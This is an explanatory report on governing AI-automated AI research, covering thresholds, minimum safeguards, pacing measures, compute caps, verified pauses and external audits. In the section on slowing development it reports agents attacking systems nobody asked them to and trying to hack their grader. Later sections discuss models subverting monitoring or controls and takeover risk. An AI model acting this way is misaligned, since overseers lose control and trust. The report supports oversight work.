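If the pace were doubling every year, the cautious rule would give the company nearly four more months to prepare. It would also cause more false alarms, since the true pace will often still be well below 2. These are acceptable if the first response is easy, such as keeping better logs, but much harder to accept if the response is to stop.

An error of a few hundredths would matter much less if there were a series of lower thresholds. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. For example, a lab might finish its logging system when the estimate reached 1.3, bring in outside examiners at 1.6, and at 2 require a new decision from its board before any large training run.

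### Whether a red line can be both concrete and relevant

A red line is a stronger kind of threshold, usually one that applies to every company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, define it as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments if anyone crosses it. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewees were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, and one doubt was whether a line could be both concrete and relevant.

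The sample probably overstates concern among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people from frontier labs. The disagreement over red lines is harder to attribute to the choice of participants, because most of them considered the risk urgent and they still disagreed.

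The requirements that a threshold be concrete and relevant conflict. A limit on the share of code that AI writes would be concrete, but a lab can cross it while people still direct the research, as Anthropic did when it passed 80%. Banning runaway self-improvement would be more relevant, though it might be too late to do much by the time anyone could prove that a runaway was happening.

Concrete thresholds can also lose their relevance. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without help. A year later the company decided that such abilities, at the level it had chosen, didn't call for stricter safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. That may have been a correct reading of the risk, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it had learned something or because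 its models were about to reach it.

Nearly all the researchers favoured measures to increase transparency. These would be useful with or without an agreed red line, particularly because companies may keep the most relevant models to themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

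In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations of it need stronger safeguards. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

A rule about configurations would cover how a company arranges the work, whatever the speed of its research. For example, it might forbid any group of agents to do all three of the following without a person making a decision at some point in between: start a large training run, change the code that scores the result, and put the new model to work. An inspector could check this by looking at the agents' permissions, without estimating anyone's productivity. The company would also know when it was about to cross the threshold, because it would have to grant the permissions first.

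Such a rule is weak because an engineer who approves everything would satisfy it. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could run the full research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people by any means. A company under that pressure could keep a person in place but remove everything that made their decision useful. The rule would therefore also need a test of whether that person understands the decision.

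### Safeguards to have ready

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) puts understanding first among its recommended safeguards. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It tries to fill a gap in IDAIS's red line on self-improvement, which requires human approval but doesn't specify what makes that approval meaningful.

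Clymer and colleagues think developers should have two safeguards in place by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering:

1. Developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and how they establish that the systems are safe.
2. Developers can detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting a training run without permission.

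They recommend two more by the time agents can rapidly improve AI to the point of catastrophe:

3. Developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally.
4. Developers have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

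Clymer and colleagues define each of these points precisely. Agents automate "most" research when a lab would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its researchers and software engineers. If agents make the staff *s* times as productive, giving them up costs the lab a fraction 1 − 1/*s* of its output. If losing half the staff costs half the output, the lab reaches this point when

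1 − 1/*s* > 1/2, so *s* > 2

The threshold is lower if the lab would lay off its least productive people, or if agents could take over some of their work. Cotra's lowest estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers is a factor of four, so Anthropic has probably passed the threshold and should have the first two safeguards now.

The other point is more distant, and Clymer and colleagues say AI may never reach it. Agents would need to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

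Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that began preparing when the paper appeared, in April 2025, would be ready in spring 2027 at the earliest. This is a good reason for a company to finish its safeguards before it reaches a threshold, rather than start on them then.

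Anthropic's plans for its own threshold include an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Automated monitoring can cover far more agent activity than people could read, but it is only as trustworthy as the models doing the monitoring. The company also plans ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour.

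Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, before the November announcement, the company completed one item, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. The company had compared the system with the efforts of outsiders who earn rewards for finding such workarounds. The system covers attempts to use Claude to make biological weapons and does little to help anyone supervise agents that build the next Claude.

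If a risk report covers models past the threshold and its redactions leave readers unable to judge the conclusions, Anthropic must also have at least one external reviewer examine the full report. In other cases, it had promised only to work towards regular reviews and to arrange one if the Trust asked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate policy on the pace of development. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

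The plans omit the first item on Clymer and colleagues' list, a requirement that staff understand how the company trains and tests its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that parts of its work may become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. Clymer and colleagues also advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess evidence about safety unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. That advice is already relevant to Anthropic, whose August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

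## Slowing development: delays, compute limits and verified pauses

Researchers need time to understand a new model after it finishes training. Suppose a team needs three months to test one, examine how agents helped to build it and fix what is wrong. If a new model arrives every six months, the team finishes three months before the next one. If research becomes four times as fast, a new model arrives about every six weeks. By the time the team finishes with the first model, it has helped to build a second, which has helped to build a third.

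Amodei argued for slowing down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation, and that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He was also worried by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

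He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical capability levels. Most of the measures companies have adopted since 2023 would gain them far less time than that.

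### Four ways to slow down

Many people in Washington and San Francisco now favour "pacing" AI, which means choosing how fast it develops instead of halting it. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what this would involve. At least four tools could slow development, and they restrict different things.

| Tool | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
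| Waiting period | Using a new model to build its successors | Research with older models, and tests of the new one |
| Cap on research compute | Some of the experiments, agent work and training that make models more capable | Serving customers and safety research |
| Delayed training run | One large run | Smaller experiments, and all the work that existing agents do |
| Joint pause | Work on more capable models at several companies, on shared terms | Whatever the terms allow |

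### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Amodei announced two delays on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make models more capable.

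Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from frontier development to alignment, security and related work, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and limited the internal deployment of one model until it has done more testing. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

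Outsiders can't easily check how much work has stopped. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The staff transfers are some evidence that the slowdown is real, since they take people off other work regardless of the training schedule.

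The waiting period is the more interesting measure for human control because it puts a delay between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one. Amodei recommends that a future law set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. He sees a wait as a principled way to distinguish everyday uses of AI in research from full recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer. Two weeks is long enough for a large set of automated tests, but probably too short for people to work out why a model behaved strangely in one, retrain it and test it again. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace took eleven weeks. The wait would also do little for control if the model were automatically put to use on day 15, regardless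 of the test results.

### What a wait costs

A 14-day wait doesn't set a lab back by 14 days, because the lab carries on with its older models. Suppose a new model would make research 1.25 times as fast. During the wait, the lab makes 14 days' progress at its old pace. With the new model it would have made 14 × 1.25 = 17.5 days' worth, so it ends the wait 3.5 old days behind. It can then make up those 3.5 days at the new pace, which takes 3.5 / 1.25 = 2.8 days. In general, if the wait lasts *w* days and the new model makes research *s* times as fast:

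*delay = w × (1 − 1/s)*

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 times | 10.5 | 45 | 67.5 |

The example assumes that the new model would speed up research by a constant amount from its first day, that the lab has the same staff and chips either way, and that nobody uses the wait to prepare. If staff would have needed a fortnight to learn how to use the model, and can practise on other work during the wait, the wait sets research back by less. It sets research back by more when the new model is a bigger improvement, which is also when people most need to study it.

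How much a new model speeds up AI progress depends on what limits research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) treats progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute is fixed, a new model has to make research labour 1.5 times as productive to make progress 1.25 times as fast, since 1.5^0.55 ≈ 1.25.

Delays from successive models add up, because each model arrives late by the total of the earlier delays and then has its own wait. Five models that each made research 1.25 times as fast would cause a total delay of 14 days, and by then the lab would be working about three times as fast as at the start. If models arrived more often than every 14 days, several would be waiting at once and the simple formula would no longer hold.

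A lab could also avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps. Amodei's proposed rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone must decide whether ten small updates count as one large one.

### Why six weeks may be worth only days

A day after Amodei's essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of both of Anthropic's measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

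The figure comes from the group's forecasting model, which projects when AI will reach milestones as it takes over more of the research. The median is the middle result across a wide range of possible futures. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as the company says it will. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

The result is plausible because a training run that starts in January can use methods that researchers discovered in November and December. The next model may arrive six weeks late but be better than it would have been. Amodei wrote that the continuing research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, while Lifland's estimate of a net delay of 2 to 3 days implies that it would make up more than nine tenths. Both could be right if Amodei meant the release of one model, because Lifland estimated when AI in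 general becomes dangerous.

Lifland expects the waiting period to matter more, because it applies to every new model:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are also medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous, because they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The group also wants a much greater slowdown than Amodei does, so it has little reason to overstate what his measures would achieve. But even if its figures for the 14-day wait were too low by a factor of five, the wait would delay the automation of research by less than three months, far short of Amodei's extra year or two.

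The training delay may still be worthwhile. Staff could spend the six weeks improving security before there are any model weights to steal. Anthropic could also find a flaw in its training process before using it to build a new model. These benefits depend on how staff use the time, which the forecast of dangerous capabilities doesn't measure.

### Limits on computing power

In August the AI Futures Project published a more ambitious set of proposals for the American government, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The project describes them as tentative, after less than a week of work, and suggests introducing them roughly in order of difficulty.

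The simplest way to slow development is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. After the pause, companies might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge which research is really about safety. A company is less likely to disguise capabilities work as safety research if its rivals can read the results.

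As an alternative to these minimum shares, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would also delay when AI systems become able to sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

Ideally, they would have independent assessors enforce a limit on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per company per month. A company could then move faster if it had strong evidence of safety. But nobody can currently measure that risk to within a percentage point, and 1% a month is a lot, since it adds up to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

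By November the group was emphasizing compute more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Under Tadepalli's formula, progress would fall to about 58% of its old pace if people did all the work, because (20/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58. It would fall to about 30% if agents did all the work and their number fell in proportion to the chips. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That would reach the bottom of Amodei's range, but they think it probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover.

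METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and after accounting for those extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If so, restricting chips would slow research more than METR's figure suggests, which Tadepalli also thinks strengthens the case for such caps.

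A cap on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research slows that research immediately, but the effect fades as the company buys more chips. If a cap cut the share from 66% to 20% and the company's total compute doubled every year, capabilities research would be back to its original amount of compute after about 21 months. A waiting period for new models has little effect at first and more later, as new models contribute more to research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining the two.

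To enforce a cap, Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job on their chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and which other jobs it launched. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs. Anything that made models more capable would count against the cap, even if it also helped safety. Each company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it hadn't counted. An outside auditor would check what the company published.

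Companies could still cheat by renting chips elsewhere or labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, two fifths more than the rule allows.

Other tools need similar records. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), a company could evade almost any limit on AI research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. For now, the public cannot verify Anthropic's claim that it keeps a new model out of capabilities research for the first 14 days.

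Developers might get some of the benefit of slowing without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic simulation to compare taking extra chips for safety research from customers with taking them from capabilities research. Taking them from customers, mostly early on, cut the simulated chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. Both results were within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research. This is a useful argument against treating delay as the only goal. But the simulation is about turning computing power into safety knowledge, and more chips don't give people more hours to understand what their agents have found.

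### Slowing down alone

The main objection to one company slowing down is that the least cautious developers could catch up, as Anthropic warns. Amodei notes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A careful company that stopped for a year could therefore lose its lead and its influence over how others behave.

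In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander opposes the view that careful companies are obliged to stop now whatever others do. If a global pause proves impossible, he proposes that they keep going and then stop together at the last safe moment, for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They could spend those months on alignment research with the most advanced models, which should teach them more than today's models can.

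This plan requires the companies to recognise the last moment when they can safely stop, which would be hard because METR could only roughly estimate even one company's past pace. They would also have to stop just when continuing was most profitable, and by then they may no longer have the lead they were saving.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could pause alone for a limited time, move staff to alignment and products in the meantime, and resume if nobody followed. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with every rival. Irving doubts that a promise to pause once others do is any easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions.

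Some invented figures show how much this changes the argument. A comment by Roger Dearnaley on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it leads and 60% if a rival does. Suppose the chance is 95% if everyone slows down, and *q* is the chance that the others follow the company's example. Stopping for good is better than carrying on if

0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80, so *q* > 57%

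If the company resumes when nobody follows, it loses much less. Suppose the failed attempt lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%. Then pausing is better if

0.95*q* + 0.78(1 − *q*) > 0.80, so *q* > 12%

The competition argument is therefore strong against stopping indefinitely but much weaker against a short trial. Irving's version has a weakness, since a rival that expects the company to resume in three months may simply wait until then. The 80% and 60% figures are also suspect, because every company is likely to believe that the world is safer if it is ahead.

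Even if every American company slowed equally, Chinese companies would gain ground. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more as AI does more of the research. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

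These replies are more convincing for a modest slowdown than for a drastic one. If companies in both countries now use two thirds of their compute for capabilities research and only the American companies cut that share to 15%, the American advantage in research compute falls from 9:1 to about 2:1. America also divides its chips among several competing companies, while China might pool its own, as Parrack acknowledges.

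Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement between the two countries is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes his group's wider plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take, which can't be determined from the risk that authoritarian states build AI first.

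Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei, whose company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, set the pace of AI development. OpenAI agrees that no single company should decide, and argues for democratic processes instead in *a blueprint for a federal framework*. Neither argument is a reason for a company to go faster in the meantime.

### What a verified pause would need

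If several companies paused together, none would fall behind the others. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. That would require well-resourced labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would also need government support because they are legally difficult. The difficulty is presumably that competition law limits what rivals can agree to.

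Anthropic lists what a credible agreement would have to specify, beginning with what triggers the pause, which might be one of the thresholds that labs already use. The agreement must also say when the pause ends. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies could wait for it without making anything safer. If the pause lasts until the labs meet a safety standard, the agreement needs a judge to decide whether they have met it, who would also settle disputes about what the rules forbid. The judge can't be one of the companies, since each would gain by ending the pause when it was ready and its rivals weren't.

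The remaining requirement is proof that the others have stopped. This is much harder to get for AI than for missiles because, as Anthropic points out, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A silo is a large, fixed structure with one purpose, so an inspector who finds one has learned most of what matters. A data centre is also hard to hide, but it looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. During most proposed pauses the chips would keep running for customers, so an inspector couldn't treat activity as a violation.

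Cheating on a pause would also be more tempting than secretly keeping a few extra missiles, which gains a country only a little. Anthropic warns that a developer who continues while others pause could take the lead. If the developer's AI was speeding up its research, a few months of secret work might be enough to do so.

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to detect, but the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that stopping only those would achieve very little. A serious pause would also have to cover small experiments and the agents that run them. These experiments use fewer chips and resemble ordinary software work. Switching off the chips would be the simplest pause to verify, but customers would lose their AI services and safety researchers would lose the models they study. Any milder pause would need inspectors whom all sides trust and detailed records of how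 companies use their chips.

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, as evidence that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. But such arrangements took decades to build, and the company doubts there is enough time for that. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for the American government to build the capacity to coordinate the pace of AI development internationally, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that America and China start preparing ways to verify an agreement now, before either has decided to make one.

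## Independent examiners and their access

Verifying an agreement between companies takes inspectors, and a company's rivals won't believe an inspector who works for that company. The public likewise has reason to doubt a lab's own report that its staff still understand and direct the research its agents do. An outside examiner who confirms the report is less independent, and deserves less trust, the more the lab controls the examiner's selection, pay, access and freedom to publish.

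An outside examiner that takes no payment from an AI company can still feel pressure to report favourable findings if it needs access to the company's models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and lends it devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves each member of the team, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor may feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings, even when its fee doesn't.

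### What an examiner of research has to see

An examiner can learn a lot about a finished model by giving it tasks, but needs access to the company itself to find out whether people control the research behind the next model.

An examiner first needs access to the company's internal models, because those models do the research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company controls its main product well but misses an internal research model with much broader permissions.

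Records of computing use can reveal training runs that nobody mentioned. If a company can't account for how its chips were used, it may be hiding something, or it may not know what its own agents are doing. Checking research records and talking to staff can help an examiner tell which. Suppose a lab claims that agents never start a large training run without a person's approval, but the examiner finds 40 large runs in the computing logs and only 38 approvals in the decision records. The lab then has two runs to explain. The examiner can also ask the people who signed the 38 approvals what they knew at the time.

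Staff also know about problems that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees "tell you what you're missing", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are loose estimates.

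| Level | Time and cost | Access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and a little internal information | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of compute and decisions, staff interviews | The company followed its release procedure, and its test results hold up | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
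| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | The company complied even if it tried hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

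A level 1 audit reveals very little about research automation, because the auditor examines one system and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. A level 2 auditor could check whether a lab follows its own rules for internal models, at least in the areas sampled, but a lab that secretly broke a cap on research compute could still pass. Catching that would take a level 3 audit. A pause between countries that expect each other to cheat would probably need level 4, which Brundage and colleagues compare to verifying an arms treaty.

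In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic look most like level 2, since METR interviewed staff and used internal data. But METR was studying the pace of progress, and a level 2 audit would also cover the company's wider safety practices.

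Any of these conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks. If a lab finishes a new model every six weeks, an eleven-week examination ends almost two models after it began. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes materially. A certificate for automated research might name the models that do the research and the permissions they have. If the lab then let agents start large training runs by themselves, the certificate would lapse until an auditor had reviewed the change. Agreeing on what counts as material is difficult, and AI has no equivalent of the thresholds that financial auditors use.

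The AI Evaluator Forum has published a more modest standard, AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that outside evaluators can use to show they worked under acceptable conditions. An evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and its pay must not depend on the results. It must also be free to choose its own methods, so that it does not just repeat tests the company picked.

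AEF-1 mostly addresses whether a company can influence the evaluator, while the assurance levels focus more on how much the evaluator can find out. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people involved. An evaluator could meet the whole standard without learning how agents help to build the next model. The assurance levels include the process and the staff from level 2 upwards, but they don't test whether staff understand the work, as a comprehension audit would.

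### Employee-like access

OpenAI used to have outsiders review its methods when it thought they couldn't run the tests themselves. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI explained that some worst-case experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major labs have. Reviewers found gaps in the evidence this way, but they could only comment on experiments OpenAI had decided to run.

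By mid-September 2026 both leading companies had promised independent evaluators much more access. Anthropic pledged to embed them in the company with the same level of access as employees. On 12 September Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, promising "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Ten days later Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, published the company's priorities for such assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two definitions her document relies on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and must state its assumptions and the risk that remains.

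Assessors would check whether the evidence for a safety case holds up and whether the team kept to its conditions. They would also look for training methods that reward deception or reward hacking, try to get past the safeguards, and test agents under realistic conditions. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. The plan covers training and internal deployment, which is an advance on testing only finished models. Its weakness is that the company writes the safety cases. If none of them includes the claim that staff understand what agents produce, an assessor who only checks safety cases will never test it. But Ahmad also wants assessors to look for risks that OpenAI has missed, so their ability to catch such gaps depends largely on how freely they can investigate.

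On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring.
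- Transluce will review the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These assignments could reveal a good deal about whether internal models are trustworthy, but none involves measuring how much of the research AI does or how well people understand it.

The access also falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the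 relationships. Ahmad described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists monitoring systems among the things the company is opening to examination, and according to Mowshowitz the assessors will also get unreleased versions of models, source code and training data as their tasks require. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily and with credible partners, but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge. The arrangement lacks unplanned conversation, which matters a lot for research automation. An engineer who wants to tell an examiner that nobody on her team reads the agents' code any more may hesitate if her employer has to hear about it first.

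The best-documented examination at Anthropic is still METR's assessment of the company's pace, which began a month before Altman's pledge. METR's access was also restricted, so it had less access than an employee.

### The right to redact

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Companies have good reasons to keep some things from their competitors, but the redactions mean that readers can't weigh that evidence themselves.

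Apollo Research has agreed that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

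Transluce controls the wording of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because those models may be doing the most advanced research. Suppose Transluce found that a released model behaved honestly in its tests and that its unreleased successor did not. It could publish only the reassuring result. It could add that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers would have trouble interpreting that warning. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers but is still part of OpenAI.

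Outsiders may not know how much an examiner was allowed to see. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for the audit by METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face incident.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a useful rule from financial auditing, that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without an adequate reason. Readers could treat redactions similarly, and regard a claim as unproven if its evidence is secret, unless someone with no stake in the company has read the full version. That person could work for a regulator or a second examiner. The company could then keep its secrets, but it would no longer benefit from hiding weak evidence.

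### The dismissals at OpenAI

An examiner also depends on staff feeling free to talk. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied the company's claims in an open letter a week later.

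OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that this was a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter states that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term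 interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. The accounts may not conflict much, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company assigned. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in enforcing such rules, because a lab that can't trust its staff with secrets will be less willing to admit examiners.

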